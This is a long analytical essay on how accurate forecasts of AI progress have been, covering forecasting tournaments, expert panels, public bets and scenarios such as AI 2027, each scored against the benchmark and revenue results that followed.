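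The average score for all resolved continuous questions on Metaculus was 2.17, compared with 0.70 for the AI questions. The AI questions may have been harder, or forecasters may have worked on them less carefully despite the prizes. But many of the AI questions closed a year or more before they resolved, which is unusual for the site, so forecasters couldn't adjust their predictions as the answer became clearer. The scores also depend on how wide a range the question writer allowed, because a very wide range makes the baseline easy to beat. The gap therefore probably exaggerates how bad the AI forecasts were.

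Prieto found no sign that accuracy fell as the horizon grew from under a year to about two years, but his estimate is imprecise. The 95% range for the change in score per unit of time runs from −0.002 to 0.002. If the unit is a day, forecasts could lose almost 1.5 points over two years, twice the average score, and still be within that range. Having more forecasters didn't improve accuracy, perhaps because 25 people are already enough.

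Earlier studies of Metaculus had reached mixed conclusions. In 2021, Dillon examined 64 resolved AI questions and found weak signs that forecasters had overestimated progress. A March 2023 analysis found that forecasters had a worse Brier score on a selection of AI questions than on the site's questions in general, especially where people kept revising their forecasts without adding much information. Metaculus responded by studying all 152 resolved AI questions and found that the forecasts were clearly better than chance but worse than the site's average.

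Prieto also looked at a smaller Metaculus tournament from 2019–20 that included some of the site's best forecasters and experts in AI safety. They averaged 1.77 on questions about quantities, much better than the 0.70 in the later tournament, and their forecasts were not consistently too high or too low. Stronger forecasters might explain the better results, but only 11 such questions had resolved, and those questions may have been easier.

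### The AI Digest survey for 2025

Around the end of 2024, AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked its readers and its followers on X to predict the state of AI a year later. It received 421 replies. According to Epoch AI, which analysed the results, 73% of respondents claimed some professional or academic experience in AI, but four-fifths of those had five years or less. Half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030, far sooner than AI Impacts' respondents did. Three-quarters put the chance that HLMI would have extremely bad results, such as human extinction, above 10%.

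| Measure | At the time of the survey | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result | Actual rise ÷ expected rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning engineering) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software problems) | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.8 |
| Cybench (computer security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.7 |
| OSWorld (ordinary computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.4 |
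| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 2.3 |

(On RE-Bench, 0 is the performance of the code that the system starts with and 1 is that of a strong human solution.)

The median forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right, but the FrontierMath median combines two groups that erred in opposite directions. Partway through the survey, OpenAI announced its o3 model and claimed a score of about 24% on FrontierMath, where the previous best was 2%. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that 138 ranked forecasters answered before the announcement and 275 after it. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) notes that the later forecasts were generally more optimistic. According to Epoch AI, the earlier group's median on FrontierMath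 was around 30% below the eventual result, and the later group's was around 10% above it. The later group may have started from too high a figure, because Epoch AI's own tests, which were used to score the forecasts, gave o3 only about 19%.

Other comparisons in the table are also less exact than they appear. The organisers of OSWorld changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so the forecasters were not predicting scores on quite the same test. The RE-Bench result covers five of the seven tasks. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) acknowledges that AI Digest didn't know about a US government evaluation on Cybench while its survey was running. The starting figure of 35% may therefore have been out of date.

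SWE-bench Verified was the only benchmark on which the median was too high. Epoch AI doubted that faulty questions had held scores down, because it thought only 5% to 10% of the questions were faulty. OpenAI's audit of February 2026 suggests a higher figure. The Decoder reports in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* that at least 59.4% of 138 problems that models often failed had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, so even a very capable system would have had trouble scoring much above 84% without having seen the answers, and the forecast of 88% was probably too high.

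About a third of respondents also gave 80% confidence ranges. Across the five benchmarks, 81% of these ranges contained the result, very close to the 80% expected from good calibration. The figure varied from 70% on Cybench to 87% on SWE-bench Verified. But the hundreds of ranges cover only five results, so they provide only five tests of calibration, and another surprise like Cybench would have made the group look overconfident.

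The forecasts were worse outside the benchmarks. Only 58% of the 80% ranges for revenue contained the true figure. AI Digest had given respondents a starting figure that used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and by December the total was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but even tripling the December figure gives only $19.2 billion. Three people who answered a copy of the question on Metaculus early in 2025 came to about the same number, $19.7 billion, according to Metaculus' *AI survey*.

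Respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for AI models. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings went up. The Brier score for the three medians is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% to each, though three questions are too few to show much about accuracy. Respondents overestimated public concern about technology, however. The median respondent expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did.

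People who expected HLMI by 2030 generally predicted higher benchmark scores than people who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Their average accuracy scores were −0.014 and +0.059 respectively, while individual scores ranged from about −6 to 2. The later group's small advantage could easily be due to chance.

### Better forecasters or better data

The benchmark forecasts for 2025 were much better than those for 2022. On MATH, the first Hypermind forecast in 2022 predicted a rise of 5.8 points, but the actual rise was 43.4, or 7.5 times as much, because of one model's result on the last possible day. The largest such ratio among the 2025 benchmarks was 1.7, on Cybench. But the ratio for MMLU in 2022, measured from GPT-3's 44%, was only slightly higher, at about 1.8. Much of the improvement is therefore due to no 2025 forecast missing by as much as the MATH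 forecast did.

The Metaculus tournament is hard to compare with the other two because it covered many more subjects and Prieto reported errors as positions in a distribution rather than as gaps between forecast and actual scores. It adds evidence that underestimating benchmark progress around 2022 wasn't limited to Hypermind.

Accuracy does seem to depend on who took part. In the summer of 2022, Metaculus and Hypermind users had almost the same information about MMLU, but the Hypermind users did much worse. A lack of data doesn't explain this, because their median forecast was below what existing methods could probably already achieve. The 2025 respondents were AI enthusiasts who followed the field closely, and few of them would have missed such a gap between forecasts and existing methods. Their optimism about HLMI doesn't explain their accuracy, however, since those who expected it later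 did just as well.

The evidence that data matters is stronger. In 2021, Steinhardt predicted even lower scores on MATH than Hypermind's forecasters did, yet his forecasts a year later were good. By then he had seen Minerva, though he had also worked harder on his numbers. In 2024, the announcement of o3 similarly moved a whole group's FrontierMath forecast from too low to slightly too high within weeks.

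Forecasters in 2021 had hardly any trend to extend, because researchers had tried only a few models on MATH and all had scored badly. A reader of Steinhardt's post suggested looking at how scores on other new benchmarks had changed. On one of them, LAMBADA, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year. Forecasters in 2021 could have used that precedent to justify much wider ranges, though not to predict when the jump would come. By the end of 2024, they had seen several benchmarks rise quickly from low scores.

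Better data and more attentive forecasters probably both helped, but luck may have mattered as much as either. Each contest covers a single period, in which a few models set most of the records. Forecasters who expect steady progress will look skilful unless scores jump just before the deadline.

### The survey for 2026

AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, repeated the survey for 2026 and closed it on 25 January. They again asked about benchmark scores, revenue and public opinion, and added questions on uplift, meaning how much AI speeds up people's work. Those questions will be harder to settle than ones about test scores. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update uplift and revenue* (2026) cites a study by METR, a group that tests AI systems, in which AI made programmers 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast, and a survey in which Anthropic's staff put their own average speedup at 4 times.

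For another question, respondents forecast how quickly METR's time horizon would double. The time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Traders on Manifold's copy of the question, *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?*, gave about a 53% chance to a doubling time of less than four months.

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the 2025 survey, published her forecasts for the end of the year in Planned Obsolescence, which she writes. In 2025 she had overestimated nearly every benchmark and badly underestimated revenue. Her median forecasts for 2026 were $110 billion for the three companies' annualised revenue and 169 on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines 37 benchmarks and then stood at 154. GPT-6 Astra reached 167 in September, according to Epoch AI's page on the model,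 so her index forecast looks about right or a little low.

Revenue may already have passed her median. Reuters reported in August that Anthropic's annualised revenue had topped $65 billion, and Axios reported in September that OpenAI's was near $70 billion. Both reports relied on unnamed sources, but if they were right, the companies' combined annualised revenue was about $135 billion with three months to go.

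Cotra was also about 80% sure that by the end of the year AI would be unable to write a paper from scratch that was fit for a top mathematics or theoretical computer science journal. By the summer she thought this forecast had failed, though she writes in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) that the case is more ambiguous than she first assumed.

Cotra's median forecast for the time horizon was 24 hours, up from just under five. In February, METR estimated about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% range from 5 to 66 hours. Cotra, who now works at METR, wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) that her forecast was already much too low, and guessed that the figure would be over 100 hours by December. But METR has few tasks that long, and it said in May that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Unless METR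 can build harder tasks in time, nobody will be able to score her forecast properly.

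## Experts and superforecasters compared

Almost anyone could enter the contests on Hypermind and Metaculus, so those contests can't show whether experts forecast their subject better than people who are good at forecasting in general. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute gave both groups the same questions in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which covered threats to humanity from AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate change. Some of the 172 questions concerned events decades away, but others asked about benchmark scores and energy prices within a few years.

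The tournament had 169 participants. The superforecasters had mostly proved themselves on political and economic questions with short deadlines, and each expert worked on one of the threats. The institute's posts give different splits between the two groups. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, while another post gives 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. The second split seems more likely, because 78 superforecasters answered a survey after the tournament, which would be an unusually high response rate if there were only 80.

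*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes four stages of forecasting and discussion. Participants first forecast alone. Superforecasters and experts then met in separate online groups. The organisers later merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and participants debated again before submitting new individual forecasts. Most spent dozens of hours on the process. The institute rewarded accurate forecasts and gave prizes for written reasons that helped others forecast better. For distant questions, which nobody could score in time, it rewarded participants for predicting each other's forecasts, a method called reciprocal scoring.

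Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither experts nor superforecasters persuaded the other group much in four months of debate, despite prizes for persuasion. The format may be part of the reason. In a comment under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one participant recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single forecast and then often waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time only the notes were any help.

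Only nine AI experts answered a question about the date of advanced AI, and only five answered another about general intelligence. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster in the tournament, did not notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, though he met only a small fraction of the participants. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, according to commenters on the institute's announcement who quote its report. They also quote its finding that 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Many people in that movement worry about AI, so any advantage the experts had on AI might come from knowing the subject or from belonging to a community that already expected fast progress.

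### Four results in AI

By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the AI outcomes that occurred. QuALITY is a benchmark of questions about long passages of text.

| What happened | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Best score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
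| Best score on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The first three rows are harder to read than the fourth because a benchmark score can take many values, and a forecaster gives almost no probability to any exact one. An analyst therefore has to divide the scale into ranges and find the probability the forecaster gave to the range that contains the result. Suppose a forecaster gives 50% to scores below 60, 25% to scores from 60 to 80, 15% to scores from 80 to 90, and 10% to anything higher. If the best system scores 93, she gave the outcome 10%. If the analyst had split the top range at 95, and she had put 7% on scores from 90 to 95 and 3% on anything higher, the same forecast would get 7%.

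So 21.4% on MATH doesn't mean the experts thought progress had a 21.4% chance of happening, and 43.5% on QuALITY may have been a good forecast. The figures are more useful for comparing the groups, since both forecast over the same ranges. On each benchmark, experts gave the actual result two to three and a half times as much probability as superforecasters did. The institute also reports that all three scores were significantly higher than people had anticipated.

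AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad in July 2025. Experts had given this an 8.6% chance of happening by then and superforecasters 2.3%, so their forecasts can be scored without ranges. Both forecasts were poor, with Brier scores of 0.84 for the experts and 0.95 for the superforecasters, when a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. The log score separates them further, at −2.45 and −3.77.

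If the four questions were independent, we could multiply the probabilities in each column, and the experts' forecasts would be about 65 times better than the superforecasters'. But the same language models raised all these scores, so the questions aren't fully independent. If they count as only one question, the experts' forecasts are about three times better, which is too small a difference to establish that AI experts forecast AI better.

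Both XPT groups also expected spending on AI to grow slowly. In *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, superforecasters put the yearly growth of spending on AI training at 6% to 11%, and experts from all fields in the tournament put it at 6% to 20%. The two ranges overlap heavily, and both are well below Epoch AI's estimates of 34% to 91%.

### Every subject together

Both groups made the opposite error on climate technology, where they overestimated progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines captured 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide directly from the air that year. The median superforecaster had expected 32 times as much, and the median expert 60 times as much.

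The forecasters underestimated progress in AI but not in hydrogen or carbon capture, so their errors on AI need a more specific explanation than a general slowness to imagine technical change. The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. Specialists may tend to expect more of their own technology than outsiders do, and be right when it is advancing quickly. This is only a guess, because it rests on two climate quantities and a few related AI results.

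Over all 38 questions, the groups were about equally accurate. The institute measured the gaps in standard deviations, a unit for how widely individual scores vary. The best and worst groups in the tournament were only 0.18 apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Educated members of the public did far worse. They scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which would put them at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament. (Accuracy on these questions was also unrelated to people's views on long-run risks.)

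Individual forecasters nevertheless did no better than the simple rules of predicting no change or extending the current trend. The institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly.

When events are unlikely, a rule that always predicts no change can outscore even a forecaster who knows the true probabilities. Suppose ten unrelated disasters each have a 5% chance of happening, and the forecaster says 5% for each. There is a 60% chance that none happens, in which case a rule that always says 0% scores better. The forecaster's expected Brier score is still better, at 0.0475 against 0.05, but it would take many such sets of questions to see the difference.

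The rules succeeded over all subjects, but they may not have worked for AI. The best MATH score rose by almost 20 points in the year after June 2022, so a forecast of no change made that summer would soon have been far too low. A trend line might have done better, but one drawn in 2022 would have depended heavily on whether it included Minerva's sudden jump.

Pooling forecasts improved accuracy more than expertise did. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, enough to move a typical participant ahead of roughly five in six of the others. The pooled forecasts may have been slightly better than the no-change rule, though the evidence is weak, and they didn't beat trend extrapolation. Pooling works because high and low guesses offset each other, but it can't correct an error that most people share, and most participants in both groups underestimated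 AI progress.

### A panel that answers every month

The institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 to track forecasts over three years. Its experts, who far outnumber the few AI specialists in the XPT, are 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. The panel also has 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public, whose answers the institute weights to match the US population. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* describes monthly surveys in which panellists also explain their forecasts. These explanations came to 1.7 million words in the first three survey waves.

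Twenty of the experts work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. That is some improvement on surveys of conference authors, but they are only about 6% of the experts, so they have little effect on the median. An expert's profession seems to matter little anyway. The institute compared the four professions on every suitable question in the first three waves and found a significant difference in 32 of 408 comparisons, when chance alone would produce about 20.

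To forecast a quantity, such as a benchmark score, each panellist gives several percentiles. The institute usually reports each group's median answer, though for some questions about probabilities it reports the average instead. Neither figure shows how much the answers vary within a group. For example, a quarter of the experts gave AI at least an 81% chance of substantially helping to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, while another quarter gave it 30% or less.

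Events have already caught up with several of the medians, or come close.

| Question | When asked | Experts' forecast | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems | Late 2025 | 14% in 2026, 33% by end of 2030 | 33% within weeks |
| AI has mastered FrontierMath | 2025 | 23% of experts expected it by end of 2030 | Hardest tier mastered in September 2026 |
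| AI substantially helps to solve a Millennium Prize Problem | 2025 | 60% chance by 2040 | A checked proof in November 2026 |
| Longest software task that AI completes 80% of the time | April–May 2026 | 3.4 hours by end of 2026 | 3 hours 6 minutes on 8 May |

The programming forecast looks like the worst miss, since progress expected to take five years happened almost at once. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the survey closed on 20 December 2025 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then scored 33%. The institute concludes that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

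A reader objected in the comments that the set had only 15 problems, so each one was worth almost seven points. When the panel answered, the four best models had each solved one problem, for a score of 7%, and between them they had solved three, or 20%. GPT-5.2 solved five. The best single model's score therefore rose from 7% to 33%, while the share of problems that at least one model could solve rose only from 20% to 33%.

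Both figures are correct, but the panel's question was about a single model, so the forecast was still wrong. The reader's point is more relevant to what the score implies about ability. A model that solves 14% of such problems on average would get at least five out of 15 by luck about once in 20 tries. Because companies release many models, the chance that at least one does so is higher. The problem set also changes every quarter, and later scores may be lower, but the forecast was about the best score so far, so the 33% would still count. Forecasters who understood this should have allowed for a lucky high score.

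On FrontierMath, more than three-quarters of the experts expected AI to fall short of mastery in 2030. The survey described mastery as solving, unaided, a typical problem that might take a doctoral student several days. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra later scored 97.6% on the hardest tier and that Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, declared that tier saturated. The test had changed in the meantime. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) describes an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Because faulty problems can keep even an excellent system from a near-perfect score, the experts may have been forecasting a test that was harder to master, but that would hardly explain an error of more than four years.

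The prize-problem forecast was closer than that of AI Impacts' 2024 survey, where the median date for AI to solve a problem of this kind was 2054. But LEAP's question required only that AI give substantial help, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis clearly meets that standard. If the chance was the same every year, 60% by 2040 implies about a 7% chance by November 2026. Even for the experts at 81%, the implied chance was only about 13%.

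LEAP's question about METR's time horizon used a success rate of 80% instead of the usual 50%. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 hours, and the median member of the public 3 hours. On 8 May, with three days of the survey left, METR added a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Claude Mythos.

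That doesn't yet prove the experts wrong. Their median can now be at most 18 minutes too high, but it could be too low by any amount. It was also below the trend. The UK AI Security Institute estimates in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) that the 80% horizon doubles every 4.2 months. At that rate, 1.5 hours in April would become about 6 hours by the end of December.

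All four questions are open to the early-resolution trap because each concerns a record or a first achievement. Several LEAP questions came due at the end of 2025, and scoring all of them would be a fairer test than collecting the forecasts that AI has already overtaken. Still, the trap can't explain a miss of four or five years on a forecast only months old unless the forecasters had also put a fair amount of probability on an early result.

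An expert panel on biological risks made a similar mistake. In the institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), most experts thought AI wouldn't match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting until about 2030 or later. Testers found that a model had done so in early 2025. Because this happened within months of the forecasts, the experts may have misjudged how good existing models were, as well as how fast the next ones would improve. But the test measures written answers, so it doesn't show that a model could guide a beginner through the same work in a laboratory.

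Later waves of LEAP include questions whose answers depend on more than progress in AI. In the ninth, from May and June 2026, the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that on 12 June, just after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models. The order didn't count because Anthropic had already released them.

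The same wave included a question about losses from cybercrime in the US, which the FBI put at nearly $21 billion in 2025. The median expert expected losses of $25 billion in 2026 if AI progress is slow through 2030 and $31 billion if it is rapid. The 2026 total will be a poor early test of these forecasts because it will be hard to say which one applies until the pace of AI progress is clear.

### Superforecasters who now expect more

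In the XPT, superforecasters expected less AI progress than experts did. In LEAP's first three waves, the two groups' forecasts were statistically indistinguishable on 69% of the questions about AI progress. Superforecasters expected less progress than experts on 26% of the questions and more on 4%.

By spring 2026, superforecasters expected some milestones sooner than experts did. The median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert did, and also gave a slightly earlier date for general intelligence. In 2025, the institute also asked both groups to predict the size of AI's effect on society by 2040, on a ten-point scale where credit cards rank at 7 and electricity at 8. When it asked the same people again nine months later, the superforecasters' average had risen by 0.39 points, to 7.89, and the experts'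 by 0.20, to 8.06.

Superforecasters may have learned from the errors of 2022, or they may update their forecasts more readily in response to news. These panellists may not be the same people who took part in the XPT, so the comparison doesn't show that any individual changed their mind.

In LEAP's fifth wave, participants predicted when AI would beat superforecasters' accuracy on ForecastBench. On this benchmark, AI systems forecast real events, and the institute compares their accuracy with that of superforecasters who answered a set of questions in 2024. The median superforecaster expected AI to reach this point by 2028, compared with 2030 for the median expert and 2033 for the public. The institute's February 2026 blog post called superforecasters the most bullish group.

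Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputed that word in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, which quotes a passage from the full report that the blog post left out. In the passage, panellists argue that AI does well on questions with plenty of data, such as weather and share prices, and badly on geopolitics. They also point out that the human standard dates from 2024 while AI systems get many attempts, so one may eventually pass it by luck. Several superforecasters who named an early date thought that passing the standard wouldn't mean much.

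The complaint is a fair warning about what the milestone means, but it doesn't change the forecast. People can expect AI to pass a test soon because they think the test is easy. The blog post had also noted that panellists disagreed about the significance of the result, so it left out less than the complaint suggests. Good Judgment also has a commercial interest in the answer.

AI has since done better than any of the three groups expected. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, which ranks one AI system above superforecasters on questions taken from prediction markets. Good Judgment had claimed a clear lead for humans on those questions. Its *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, published that spring, put the superforecasters' Brier score on them at about 0.039 and the best AI's at 0.059.

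In the same announcement, 17 AI entries rank ahead of superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard, which covers only questions that the benchmark generates from data. That ranking can change quickly. Four Google DeepMind models were above the superforecasters in March, but three had dropped below them by April as more questions resolved.

Saying that AI matches superforecasters is also a weaker claim than saying it beats them. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, a post by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, explains that the two are statistically indistinguishable, which could mean that they are equally good or that there aren't yet enough results to separate them. The Forecasting Research Institute is more cautious, writing on its page for the *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*, a dashboard of forecasts made by AI, that the best models "approach" superforecasters'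 accuracy. By November, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* was claiming that AI equals or beats the best people on ordinary forecasting questions, though not yet on questions about what would happen if some condition were met. If AI takes a clear lead on the main leaderboard before 2028, the superforecasters' predicted date will have been too late, though closer than the experts'.

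## Bets, scenarios and targets from people close to AI development

Few of LEAP's experts work at the companies that build the leading models. People at those companies see systems before release, and a circle of researchers and writers around them follows the work closely, so they might judge the remaining distance better than other experts. They also have more reasons to say things they don't believe. A chief executive who names a date may be making a forecast, setting a target for staff, or promoting the company. A forecast succeeds only if it is accurate, but a company can meet a target by defining it loosely, and a boast can attract investors even if it never comes true.

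### Three bets

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two AI safety researchers, had argued for years about whether AI progress would be gradual or come in sudden leaps. In late 2021 and early 2022 they looked for a milestone they disagreed about, and settled on whether an AI built before the contest could win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. They staked their reputations on the outcome, but no money. Christiano, who expected gradual progress, put the chance below 8%, and Yudkowsky put it above 16%.

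AI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website by AI Forecast Ledger whose verdicts two AI models check, marks this as a hit for Yudkowsky. But he gave it a chance of only 16% or a little more, so he wasn't predicting that it would happen. If we take Yudkowsky's forecast as 16% and Christiano's as 8%, their log scores are −1.83 and −2.53, and a forecast of 50% would have scored better than both. The result favours Yudkowsky by two to one. Had AI missed gold, the evidence would have favoured Christiano by only 0.92 ÷ 0.84, or 1.1 to one, so Yudkowsky could gain much more from this question than he could lose.

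Christiano also gave an AI less than a 4% chance of solving the hardest problem on the exam, which under his rule was usually the sixth. Google DeepMind's system solved five of the six problems in 2025 but missed the sixth, so he was right.

In January 2023, Bryan Caplan, a George Mason University economist who isn't close to AI development, bet $500 at even odds against Matthew Barnett, an AI forecasting researcher. ChatGPT had just gotten a D on one of Caplan's midterm exams, and Caplan wins if no AI can earn As on at least five of six of his exams by the end of January 2029. In March 2023, GPT-4 got an A on the same midterm, and Caplan wrote that he now expected to lose. One exam doesn't settle the bet, and the deadline is more than two years away, but Caplan abandoned his forecast within about two months of making it.

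The third bet is harder for the optimist to win. At the end of 2024, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, and Miles Brundage, who had recently left a senior policy job at OpenAI, agreed on a list of ten tasks. If AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity. If it can't, Brundage gives $20,000. At those stakes, Brundage needs a 91% chance of winning to break even, though people may accept poor odds on a charity bet to make a point.

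Seven of the tasks resemble skilled everyday work, such as following the plot of a new film, writing legal briefs without inventing cases, or producing 10,000 lines of code without bugs. The other three are a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, a screenplay worthy of an Oscar, and a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel. Brundage therefore needs AI to complete at least one of these three, even if it completes the other seven. One of the seven is to turn published proofs into a form that a computer can check, and AI looks close to doing this after the machine-checked proofs of 2026. The mathematics might even persuade the judges that AI has completed the discovery task. The writing prizes look further off. In November 2026 the blogger thezvi, in *AI #196*, still rated AI systems "remarkably bad" at writing.

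### Kokotajlo's two scenarios

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI, published *What 2026 Looks Like* in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. It is a year-by-year story of 2022 to 2026 in which chatbots become popular, companies invest heavily in language models, and AI assistants come into everyday use. In early 2025, Jonny Spicer checked the claims for 2022 to 2024 and judged more of them right than wrong.

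Kokotajlo got the general direction of AI right when few people were trying to describe it in such detail. But many of his claims are hard to prove wrong. For example, he expected chatbots to be fun to talk to but erratic, and a lenient reader could have said that of them in almost any year since. His more specific predictions were sometimes too slow and sometimes too fast. He expected AI to play Diplomacy, a board game that depends on negotiation, as well as human experts in 2025, but Meta's program Cicero was already beating most human players in an online league in 2022. He also expected AI-driven censorship and persuasion to split the internet into separate ideological territories by about now, and it has not split that completely.

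In April 2025 he and four co-authors published a second scenario, *AI 2027*, with far more numbers. In it, AI takes over programming in early 2027, then AI research, and becomes far more capable than people by the end of that year. Todd notes that they were describing the single most likely course of events, and that their median forecasts were later. They therefore thought real progress would probably be slower than in the scenario.

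*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) measures how far actual progress is behind the scenario with a "pace of progress" multiplier. If a quantity takes nine months to rise as far as it does in six months of the scenario, its multiplier is 0.67. As a rough example, OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. In the scenario, the leading company reaches $500 billion in June. OpenAI reached that value by October, so it took about six months instead of two, for a multiplier of about a third.

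| Measure | In the scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85%, from 72% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | By October 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success | Two versions of the curve | 0.66 or 1.04 times the pace |

The last row has two answers because the graph the authors first published contained an error. Progress matched the curve they say they should have drawn but fell well short of the one they published. The published curve seems the fairer test because it is the forecast readers saw.

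They estimated that progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace, though the figure depends on how the measures are combined. Averaging within each category first gives 58% to 66%. Treating every prediction separately gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, which they consider a worse guide. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the takeoff that the scenario places in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. They expected it to happen even later, because they thought growth in computing power and staff would slow.

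The estimate rose as more data came in. A note added to the February post gives about 75% as of July 2026, and Todd reports 70% to 90% from the group's August update. Revenue has grown faster than in the scenario. The scenario's leading company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026, while by Todd's figures Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year that month. So far the scenario, which critics dismissed as wild, has been somewhat too fast on most of its measures and too slow on revenue, but few of its dramatic events were due in this period.

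### The November 2026 revision

METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic with access to data on unreleased models. Their *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, concludes that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. They guess that AI's help with the research accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

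Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took these numbers to mean that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be (2^0.8 is 1.74). In *AI 2027*, AI doesn't speed up progress that much until five months later. This comparison covers only one quantity, the one the scenario depends on. It doesn't continue the series that went from 65% to 75%, because those figures averaged many measures. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo had listed AI's contribution to software research among the things running behind the scenario's pace.

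The group had not expected this. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had described their forecasts as only slightly shorter than before. Their model had a version for each forecaster's assumptions, and even Kokotajlo's, the most aggressive, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November. Kokotajlo had also given a 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive before 2029. They define this roughly as the point when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. After the METR report, all of them expected it in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down.

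People who follow AI for a living, and who already expected faster progress than almost anyone else, had underestimated it again, as had others with good access. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 times about six weeks before METR's report, according to the same post. Forecasters who believed Anthropic's estimate would have been less surprised.

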